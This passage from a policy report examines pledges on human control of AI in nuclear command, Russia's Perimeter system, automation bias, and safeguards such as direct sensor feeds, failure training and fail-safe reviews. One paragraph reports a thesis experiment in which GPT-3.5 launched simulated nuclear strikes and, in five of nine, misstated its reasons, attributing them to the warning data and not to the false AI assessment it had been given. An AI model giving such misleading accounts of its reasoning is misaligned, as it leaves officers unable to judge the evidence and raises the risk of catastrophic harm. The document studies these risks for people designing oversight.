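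At least some of those involved meant to leave out early warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the NDAA section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over the use of weapons.

The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, but it is unclear whether the promise still stands. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby treated the 2018 posture review as sufficient, and that review predates the promise. Section 1638 is more secure because only Congress can repeal it, but it would be hard to enforce because it states only what "should not" happen.

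American commanders still endorse the principle of human control. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also said his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible, but using AI this way makes it more important to know what the humans can check. Shanahan adds that the White House's 2025 AI plan did not mention further talks on the subject with China or anyone else.

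### The only promise about automation bias

Under the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn et al.). Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

According to Shanahan, an early draft also included the promise of human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Its training provision covers military AI in general, so it could still apply to a missile-warning officer who uses AI. But a state could meet it with a short course, and students in Skitka's experiments who had learned about automation bias still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

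A provisional text of May 2025, from talks on autonomous weapons under a separate UN convention, goes further by calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". But it covers weapons that select their own targets, so it would not apply to a warning system that only advises a president.

### The General Assembly's demand

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will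 not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution's demand covers more than the Lima statement because it applies to whole systems as well as to the final decision. American doctrine counts attack warning as part of nuclear command and control, so the demand arguably extends to early warning, though the resolution never mentions it. The resolution is not legally binding.

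Its preamble does mention automation bias, but as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design", where a machine's errors begin. Automation bias usually means something that occurs later, when a person believes the machine's output, and better training data would not necessarily prevent that.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives several of their reasons.

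| Government | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Britain, France, United States | Against | The text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the three Western states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooked risks outside nuclear command systems, and differences in how states run and disclose theirs |

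The British and French votes seem odd given the two countries' earlier promise, which the preamble quotes with approval. Britain and France may have thought the new wording restricted useful software, and they may also have been reluctant to let other states define a commitment they had written themselves.

The American vote was part of a wider change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices.

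At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has such weapons, said that AI in "early warning systems" and other systems could raise nuclear risks, and they called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*.

### Russia and Perimeter

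Russia does not appear to have made a public promise like the American or Chinese one. At the UN, it objected to the forum and the timing, which leaves open whether it would accept the principle in talks among nuclear-armed states.

Russia's position is especially important because it inherited Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic launch system often called the Dead Hand. Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them. In their accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to fire would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version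 without a crew but did not build it.

The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Outsiders do not know how much Russia has changed it since then, or whether it now uses AI.

If these accounts are right, a false radar warning could not set off Perimeter by itself, because the system acts only after detecting explosions. Perimeter may even make a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on a warning. But if the sensors wrongly indicated explosions while communications had failed for another reason, the crew in the bunker would have to judge the system's assessment almost alone, with nobody to call.

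The Lima wording would permit this version of Perimeter, because a person still decides. It would forbid the version without a crew.

### Would the mistaken launch break a promise?

The table applies each promise to the president who believes a false machine assessment.

| Promise | What it covers | Would the launch break it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision | Probably not, if an officer reviewed the warning |
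| Britain, France and United States, 2022 | The same, with "control and involvement" | Arguably, if officers could not check the label |
| China and United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638 | Weapons, genuine orders and human action to carry them out | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training for people who use military AI | Only if the state had neglected the training |
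| General Assembly, 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Arguably, if officers could not check the label |

If software sent its assessment directly to the president's screen, there would be serious doubt that the United States was keeping its 2022 promise, because no person would have reviewed the information before it reached him. But a government could reply that the president was himself the human in the loop. The arrangement would still not violate the Lima statement.

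These promises would be even harder to apply to a false report from outside nuclear command. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was not part of any nuclear system. If its report had started a crisis that ended in a nuclear launch, the governments involved could have kept every promise in the table except, perhaps, the one on training. Pakistan's objection to the resolution and Shanahan's concern about AI in neighbouring intelligence systems both cover this kind of case.

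### What the promises achieve

Even a biased person is a better safeguard than none. A fully automatic system would fire on every false warning it received, whereas one that requires a human decision would fire only on those a leader accepted. That requirement would cut the risk of firing on a false warning roughly twelvefold if leaders accepted false warnings as often as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, about 8 per cent of the time, but by only about a third if they accepted them as often as the students in Skitka's first study, 65 per cent of the time. Neither group was judging a nuclear warning, so these figures show only how much the pledge's value depends on the person deciding.

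The pledge has this benefit only where a government might otherwise have let a machine fire. The United States already requires a president's order, so the pledge does not change how many false warnings arrive or how many a president would accept. Its main value there may be in persuading other governments to rule out letting a machine fire. McGuire points out that China is rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy, and Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Lima statement was "a valuable first step".

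RSIS defends the General Assembly's resolution on similar grounds, arguing that it gives governments without nuclear weapons a regular place to raise the subject and a standard to which they can hold the nuclear-armed states. The benefit is modest, but a more demanding text might have interested the nuclear-armed states even less.

There is also a good argument for allowing AI in early warning. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to help greatly with detection. If software can remove most false tracks without losing real missiles, a pledge to exclude it would let more false warnings through. The gap in the wording partly reflects this judgment. Critics who want to close the gap need a rule that controls how people use the software without forbidding it.

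Shanahan supports the pledges but wants governments to do more. He argues that agreement about the launch decision "overshadows" the harder problem of false confidence in the information leaders receive. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published in April 2026 by the Indian think tank ORF, called the resolution a cautious move and said rivalry and uneven commitments would limit its effect.

### Why nobody can check

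Satellite photographs let arms-control inspectors count missile silos but cannot show whether a computer waits for a person's approval. The two versions of Perimeter, with and without a crew, could use the same rockets, sensors and bunker. A government could also change the software after an inspection. Governments have good reason to refuse inspections of nuclear command, since the details could help an enemy disable it. Vaddi says that how each country's military is adopting AI is "obviously a well-kept secret".

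An inspector with full access to the software could confirm that the system requires approval, but not that the person giving it examines the evidence. To check that, the inspector would have to watch exercises in which officers receive false labels and count how many they reject. No government is likely to let a rival do this, because the results would show how easily its officers can be fooled.

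Governments could first agree on definitions. RSIS lists what they have yet to settle, including what human control means and what counts as oversight. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state could publish what an officer must check before forwarding a machine's assessment. Other states still could not verify that officers made those checks, but they would know what the state had promised.

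Shanahan wants American leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in assessments that support nuclear options. A government could adopt this rule without any agreement with other countries. If the rule also covered detection software, the president in the example would at least know that a machine had supplied the label, though he might still believe it.

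## Safeguards within the warning chain

A president has little chance of detecting a false warning himself, so most proposals for reducing automation bias concern the people and software that handle the warning before it reaches him. Some are meant to prevent false labels, and others to help an officer notice one in time.

### One fault behind two screens

Suppose a warning centre uses a single program to process both satellite and radar data. During a crisis, a file of simulated missiles left over from a test gets into that program. The real satellites and radars detect nothing. (The example is invented, but it combines the stray test data of November 1979 with the central processing planned for FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system.)

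In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, the satellite screen shows 200 missiles in the first minute. NORAD reports moderate confidence at the fourth minute, because only one kind of sensor seems to have detected anything. A general starts briefing the president at about the tenth. At the twelfth, the radar screen shows the same 200 missiles, and NORAD raises its confidence to high. The president hears that both satellites and radars show the missiles, and has five minutes left to decide.

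Everyone has followed the rule of dual phenomenology, but the radar screen has added no evidence, because both screens are showing the same file.

### Separate sensors, software and training data

The most direct safeguard is to give officers sensor data that bypasses the shared program. If the program falsely reported a missile attack, a direct feed from a radar site would show no missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had such feeds in November 1979 and noticed within a minute that the feeds contradicted NORAD's display.

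Direct sensor feeds expose faults in processing but are less useful when a sensor detects something real and the system misidentifies it. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), congressional auditors at GAO judged that NORAD could have prevented the computer failures of 1979 and 1980. They expected false launch reports to recur because nobody could build a system that covered every exception.

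The software must also be separate. A second computer running the same program would probably repeat the first one's mistake. If the software uses machine learning, the training data should be separate too. If engineers wrongly labelled a cloud reflection as a missile, two models trained on those records could both report a launch when a similar reflection appeared, even if different companies had built them.

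Keeping parts of the warning chain separate is expensive. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the repairs after the false alarms had cost more than $16 million, although the faulty chip cost 46 cents. According to a summary of the testimony on the legal website Justia, GAO also found that the warning system still used incompatible computers. Different equipment is less likely to share a fault, but it can make results harder to compare. The Space Force could keep a direct radar feed beside the combined display and still have FORGE match satellite and radar tracks in one place.

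### Showing sources and doubt on the screen

A display could list the sensors and software behind each track and let the officer open the original readings. In the example, he would then see that both screens used the same processor and that he might have only one observation. He would still need to telephone a radar site, because a shared processor would not prove that the missiles were false.

The display could also give a probability if engineers have checked it against real results. Of 1,000 tracks that the software rates as 60 per cent likely to be missiles, about 600 should turn out to be missiles. Engineers can check this because satellites regularly observe real missiles. They cannot check the probability of a nuclear attack in this way, so a precise figure for it would look more reliable than it is.

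The evidence on whether better displays help is mixed. Officers used their direct sensor data in 1979 and 1980, but the adviser on the Vincennes did not look at the altitude reading in front of him, and many of Skitka's students ignored accurate gauges. More noticeable warnings may not be enough either. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, which was meant to add more prominent alerts and suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training, and videos suggested that the instructions were easy to ignore. The effect of the changes was still unclear when US regulators opened a new investigation the following April.

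Explanations can increase misplaced trust because a well-written reason may seem like extra evidence. In five of the nine strikes that GPT-3.5 launched in the undergraduate thesis on nuclear crises, it did not give the false AI assessment as a reason and wrote that the warning data themselves looked dangerous. An officer who read that explanation could have concluded that a second system had independently found signs of an attack. The sample is tiny, but it shows why an officer needs a link to the readings as well as the written reasons.

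### A human judgment before the machine's label

An officer could first examine the sensor data and record whether he thinks they show a missile, and only then see the software's label. This should reduce anchoring on the label. It would also let commanders measure automation bias by counting how often the label changes an officer's answer from right to wrong.

In laboratory experiments, people followed wrong advice far less often when it came after their first answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also used different people and tasks. People who answer first may also stick with their own mistakes, as many young civilians in the aircraft survey apparently did.

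Officers could do this only for the few potential missile events that seemed to threaten North America, not for each of the 6,500 that the Space Force was tracking every month. In the first half of 1980, NORAD held 69 conferences about such threatening events, or about one every two and a half days. In a large attack, an officer would have to judge the raid as a whole.

Commanders might also add a second reviewer, but he may simply defer to the first. Suppose each officer, working alone, would miss 20 per cent of false alarms. If they judge independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if the second accepts the first's answer three times in four without checking, they will miss:

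0.20 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 16 per cent

Skitka found no benefit from a second crew member. Having each reviewer record an answer before hearing the other's should help, but only if they also use different sources. Two officers who independently study the screens in the example could both conclude that an attack is under way.

### Practice with a system that fails

Instructors can insert false tracks and wrong labels into exercises so that officers learn to recognize a failure and respond to it. This mainly addresses commission errors. To address omission errors, instructors also have to simulate missiles that the software fails to report.

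Two experiments support this kind of training. In the thesis experiment, one earlier failure seemed to remove the AI's influence. In Skitka's experiment, lessons about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Neither shows how long the benefit lasts.

Training may have to start again when the equipment changes. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system went on to trust other systems that might be less capable. An officer who has spent years with a reliable missile detector might similarly trust new software that infers an enemy's intentions.

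If exercises include only false warnings, officers may learn to reject every warning, so exercises also need true warnings that look doubtful. Simulated attacks must also stay off the live system. GAO expected NORAD's new test centre in Colorado Springs, separate from its operational computers, to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm.

### Labels on AI-produced intelligence

A label on an intelligence report could state which claims came from AI, what sources the AI used and whether a person had checked the claims. To be useful, the label would have to stay attached when an analyst reformatted the report or an aide summarised it. It would address commission errors by readers who do not know they are relying on a machine.

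The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 is the clearest argument for such labels. A label might have led someone to ask for the manifest earlier, though nobody knows whether the commanders would have heeded the label.

A label that only mentions AI will also become less useful as more analysts use AI. If 95 per cent of false reports and 90 per cent of accurate ones carry the label, seeing it raises the odds that a report is false by only about 6 per cent. Readers would learn more from a statement of whether an analyst had compared the central claim with the original source. AI labels would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the decisive error was in a database that people maintained.

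### Software that argues against an alarm

Sankaran proposes an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alarm is false, to give officers better grounds for doubting it. He points out that in 1983 officers had to judge this by instinct. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellites' warning, and Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against raising US readiness when some Soviet forces went on alert during the Able Archer exercise. A presidential advisory board later concluded that the American officers had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

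Some safeguards would not require machine learning. A program could check the moon's position, the sun's angle, the test schedule and recent notices of rocket launches, which are relevant to the alarms of 1960, 1979, 1983 and 1995 respectively. It could also compare a new track with objects falling out of orbit. According to GAO, NORAD's computers already tracked satellites through orbital decay and predicted where they would land, so this comparison might have helped identify the spent rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar reported as a missile.

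Sankaran would train the algorithm on past false alarms, but there have been few serious ones. The thousands of routine conferences Hart and Goldwater counted would provide many more examples, though mostly of events officers already dismiss easily.

The software must also find no convincing innocent explanation for most real attacks. Suppose it finds one for 90 per cent of false alarms and 30 per cent of real attacks. The odds of an attack then fall to a third if the software finds an explanation, and rise sevenfold if it doesn't. If the president already puts the chance of attack at 91 per cent, an innocent explanation lowers it only to about 77 per cent, while a failure to find one raises it to almost 99 per cent.

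Sankaran hopes the software will reassure leaders that they are approving "a valid and justified course of action". The main danger in the proposal is that this reassurance could encourage a launch when the software finds no objection. In the example, the software would probably find nothing wrong if its data came from the faulty program. An enemy who knew what it checked could also time a real attack to resemble a harmless event. Sankaran reports no test of the proposal.

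### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that military AI be required to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A "model card" would record the tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses. The proposal concerns lethal weapons generally, but the Pentagon could also apply it to warning software, to address errors in how the software labels what it detects before officers see them.

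To show with 95 per cent confidence that software loses fewer than one real missile in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 real tracks without a loss. Hayes's upper figure for a quiet shift is 20 real missiles, so at three such shifts a day, collecting the tracks would take 500 days. The certificate would apply only to the conditions in the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of an image-recognition model trained on Houston that would do poorly in Germany or Russia. Engineers would have to repeat at least some tests after each update.

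The history of NORAD's computers offers some support for testing warning systems before buying them. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs directed NORAD to use standard military equipment, which GAO found inadequate for missile warning. A test against NORAD's own requirements could have exposed this before the purchase. But GAO found no link between how the military bought the computers and the later false alarms. Passing such a test also could not guarantee that a chip would never fail or that staff would keep test data off a live screen.

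The Army fielded Patriot even though testers had already found the classification fault that later contributed to the Tornado's loss. Certification protects people only if the buyer has to reject a system that fails a test or have it repaired.

### Limits on opaque models

A government could exclude machine-learning models from missile warning altogether, because even their designers may be unable to explain a particular output. Under a milder rule, a model could mark a track as doubtful but could not delete it or declare an attack, so the officer would still have the evidence he needed to disagree.

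Excluding the models would lose any accuracy they add, including much of the 80 per cent cut in false tracks reported for Northrop's software. It would not have prevented the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from conventional computers. Older software can also be hard to understand. According to a letter published by the National Security Archive, tests could not reproduce the failure of November 1979.

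Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American method for deciding where to use AI in nuclear command, a network of more than 200 programmes. The Federation recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts, such as launch authority, and comparing it with simpler upgrades or changes in procedure before using it elsewhere. This comparison is sensible because an opaque model is hardest to justify where ordinary software can do the same job.

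### National fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use. Each government can conduct one without negotiating with anyone. The term "fail-safe" goes back at least to 1958, when the US Air Force used it to describe bombers that would not continue to their targets without a further order.

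Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, finds that only the United States is known to have held comprehensive reviews. An independent commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992. The only publicly known result is that the Navy later added coded controls to its Trident submarine missiles. Congress ordered the second in a law for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare.

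The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) describes the second review as aiming to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, "including through false warning of an attack". Reviewers could therefore have looked for a program that feeds two supposedly independent screens, but it is not publicly known whether they did. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing.

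The Nuclear Threat Initiative's examples of safeguards are coded locks, physical safety switches and a rule that no single person can launch a weapon. These make unauthorised or accidental use harder, but they would not stop a president who gives a valid order because he believes a false warning. A review of safeguards would reduce that danger only if it also examined how the warning reaches him.

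In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams, its author, argues that earlier reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. AI could undermine all three assumptions. She notes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both groups.

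Such a review would have to cover more than the warning computers. Williams lists intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations among the areas where AI could shape a leader's view of a threat. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention work on using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a review has worked, because governments keep the findings secret. France publishes more than most about its safeguards, including how it separates the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but the workshops have not led to a published review.

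### The same alarm with the safeguards in place

With the safeguards, an officer in the example could show that the attack was false before NORAD's first report at the fourth minute. The times in the table are estimates, and the first two are based on past alarms. In 1979, officers compared displays within a minute, and in June 1980, about three minutes after Strategic Air Command's first false display, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing.

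| Measure | Would it catch the false attack? | Time needed during the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sensor feed | Yes, because it bypasses the faulty program | 1 minute |
| Source shown on the display | Only if the officer then calls a radar site | Seconds to read, 3 minutes to call |
| Training with failures | Only if it leads him to check the feed or call | 1–3 minutes |
| Judgment before the label | Only if he has the direct feed | 1–2 minutes |
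| Displayed probability | No, if the faulty program calculates it | None |
| Software that argues against the alarm | Yes, if it has separate data or knows about the test | 1–2 minutes to run and read |
| Label on AI-produced intelligence | No | None |
| Certification | Perhaps, if testers try stray data | None, but months beforehand |
| Limit on opaque models | No, because the fault is a misplaced file | None |
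| Fail-safe review | Perhaps, if reviewers trace both screens to their source | None, but about two years beforehand |

Doing several checks one after another could use up the president's time. One minute with the direct feed, three on the telephone, two for a second officer's judgment and two with the opposing software add up to eight minutes, more than the seven Blair allows for the president's deliberation. Staff could do them all at once in about three minutes, but that is still more than a third of the flight time of a submarine-launched missile that arrives in eight minutes.

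Added caution can delay a true warning. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry in 1980, when they noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had already decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began during the search for the source of the error. An enemy might even cause small false alarms first to make officers doubt a real warning.

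One way to limit the delay is to forward the warning immediately, marked "direct sensors not yet checked", while the checks continue. Commanders could take reversible precautions, and the president would hear how much remained unknown. This works only if every aide repeats the mark. Commanders would also need a rule for what to do when a check is impossible because the direct feeds have failed or the enemy has destroyed the sensors.

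### Strength of the evidence

Even the laboratory results are indirect evidence, because the participants were not serving missile-warning officers. The list below ranks measures by the quality of the evidence for them, so a measure near the bottom could still work well.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate sensor feeds and software | Helped officers reject the false displays of 1979 and 1980 | Little help when the sensors detect a real but harmless object |
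| 2 | Training with failures | Two experiments with students or volunteers | May teach people to reject true warnings |
| 3 | Sources and raw data on the display | Useful in 1979 and 1980 | People may not look, as on the Vincennes |
| 4 | Judgment before the label | Lower error rates in experiments that used this order | Those experiments differed in other ways |
| 5 | Fail-safe reviews | One known result, the Trident controls | Secret findings; no AI-informed review made public |
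| 6 | Certification before purchase | Histories of Patriot and NORAD's computers | Proposal only; buyers can ignore a bad result |
| 7 | Labels on AI-produced intelligence | The false report about a Chinese ship | One incident, with no comparison |
| 8 | Limits on opaque models | Known weaknesses of machine learning | Would not have stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| 9 | Software that argues against an alarm | None; no test reported | Finding no objection could encourage a launch |

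The last of these would be fairly inexpensive to begin testing. Engineers could run the software on unlabelled data from real launches and past false alarms, and count how often it explained away a real missile. They could then give officers the same cases with and without the software's arguments, including some in which the software and the display share a fault.
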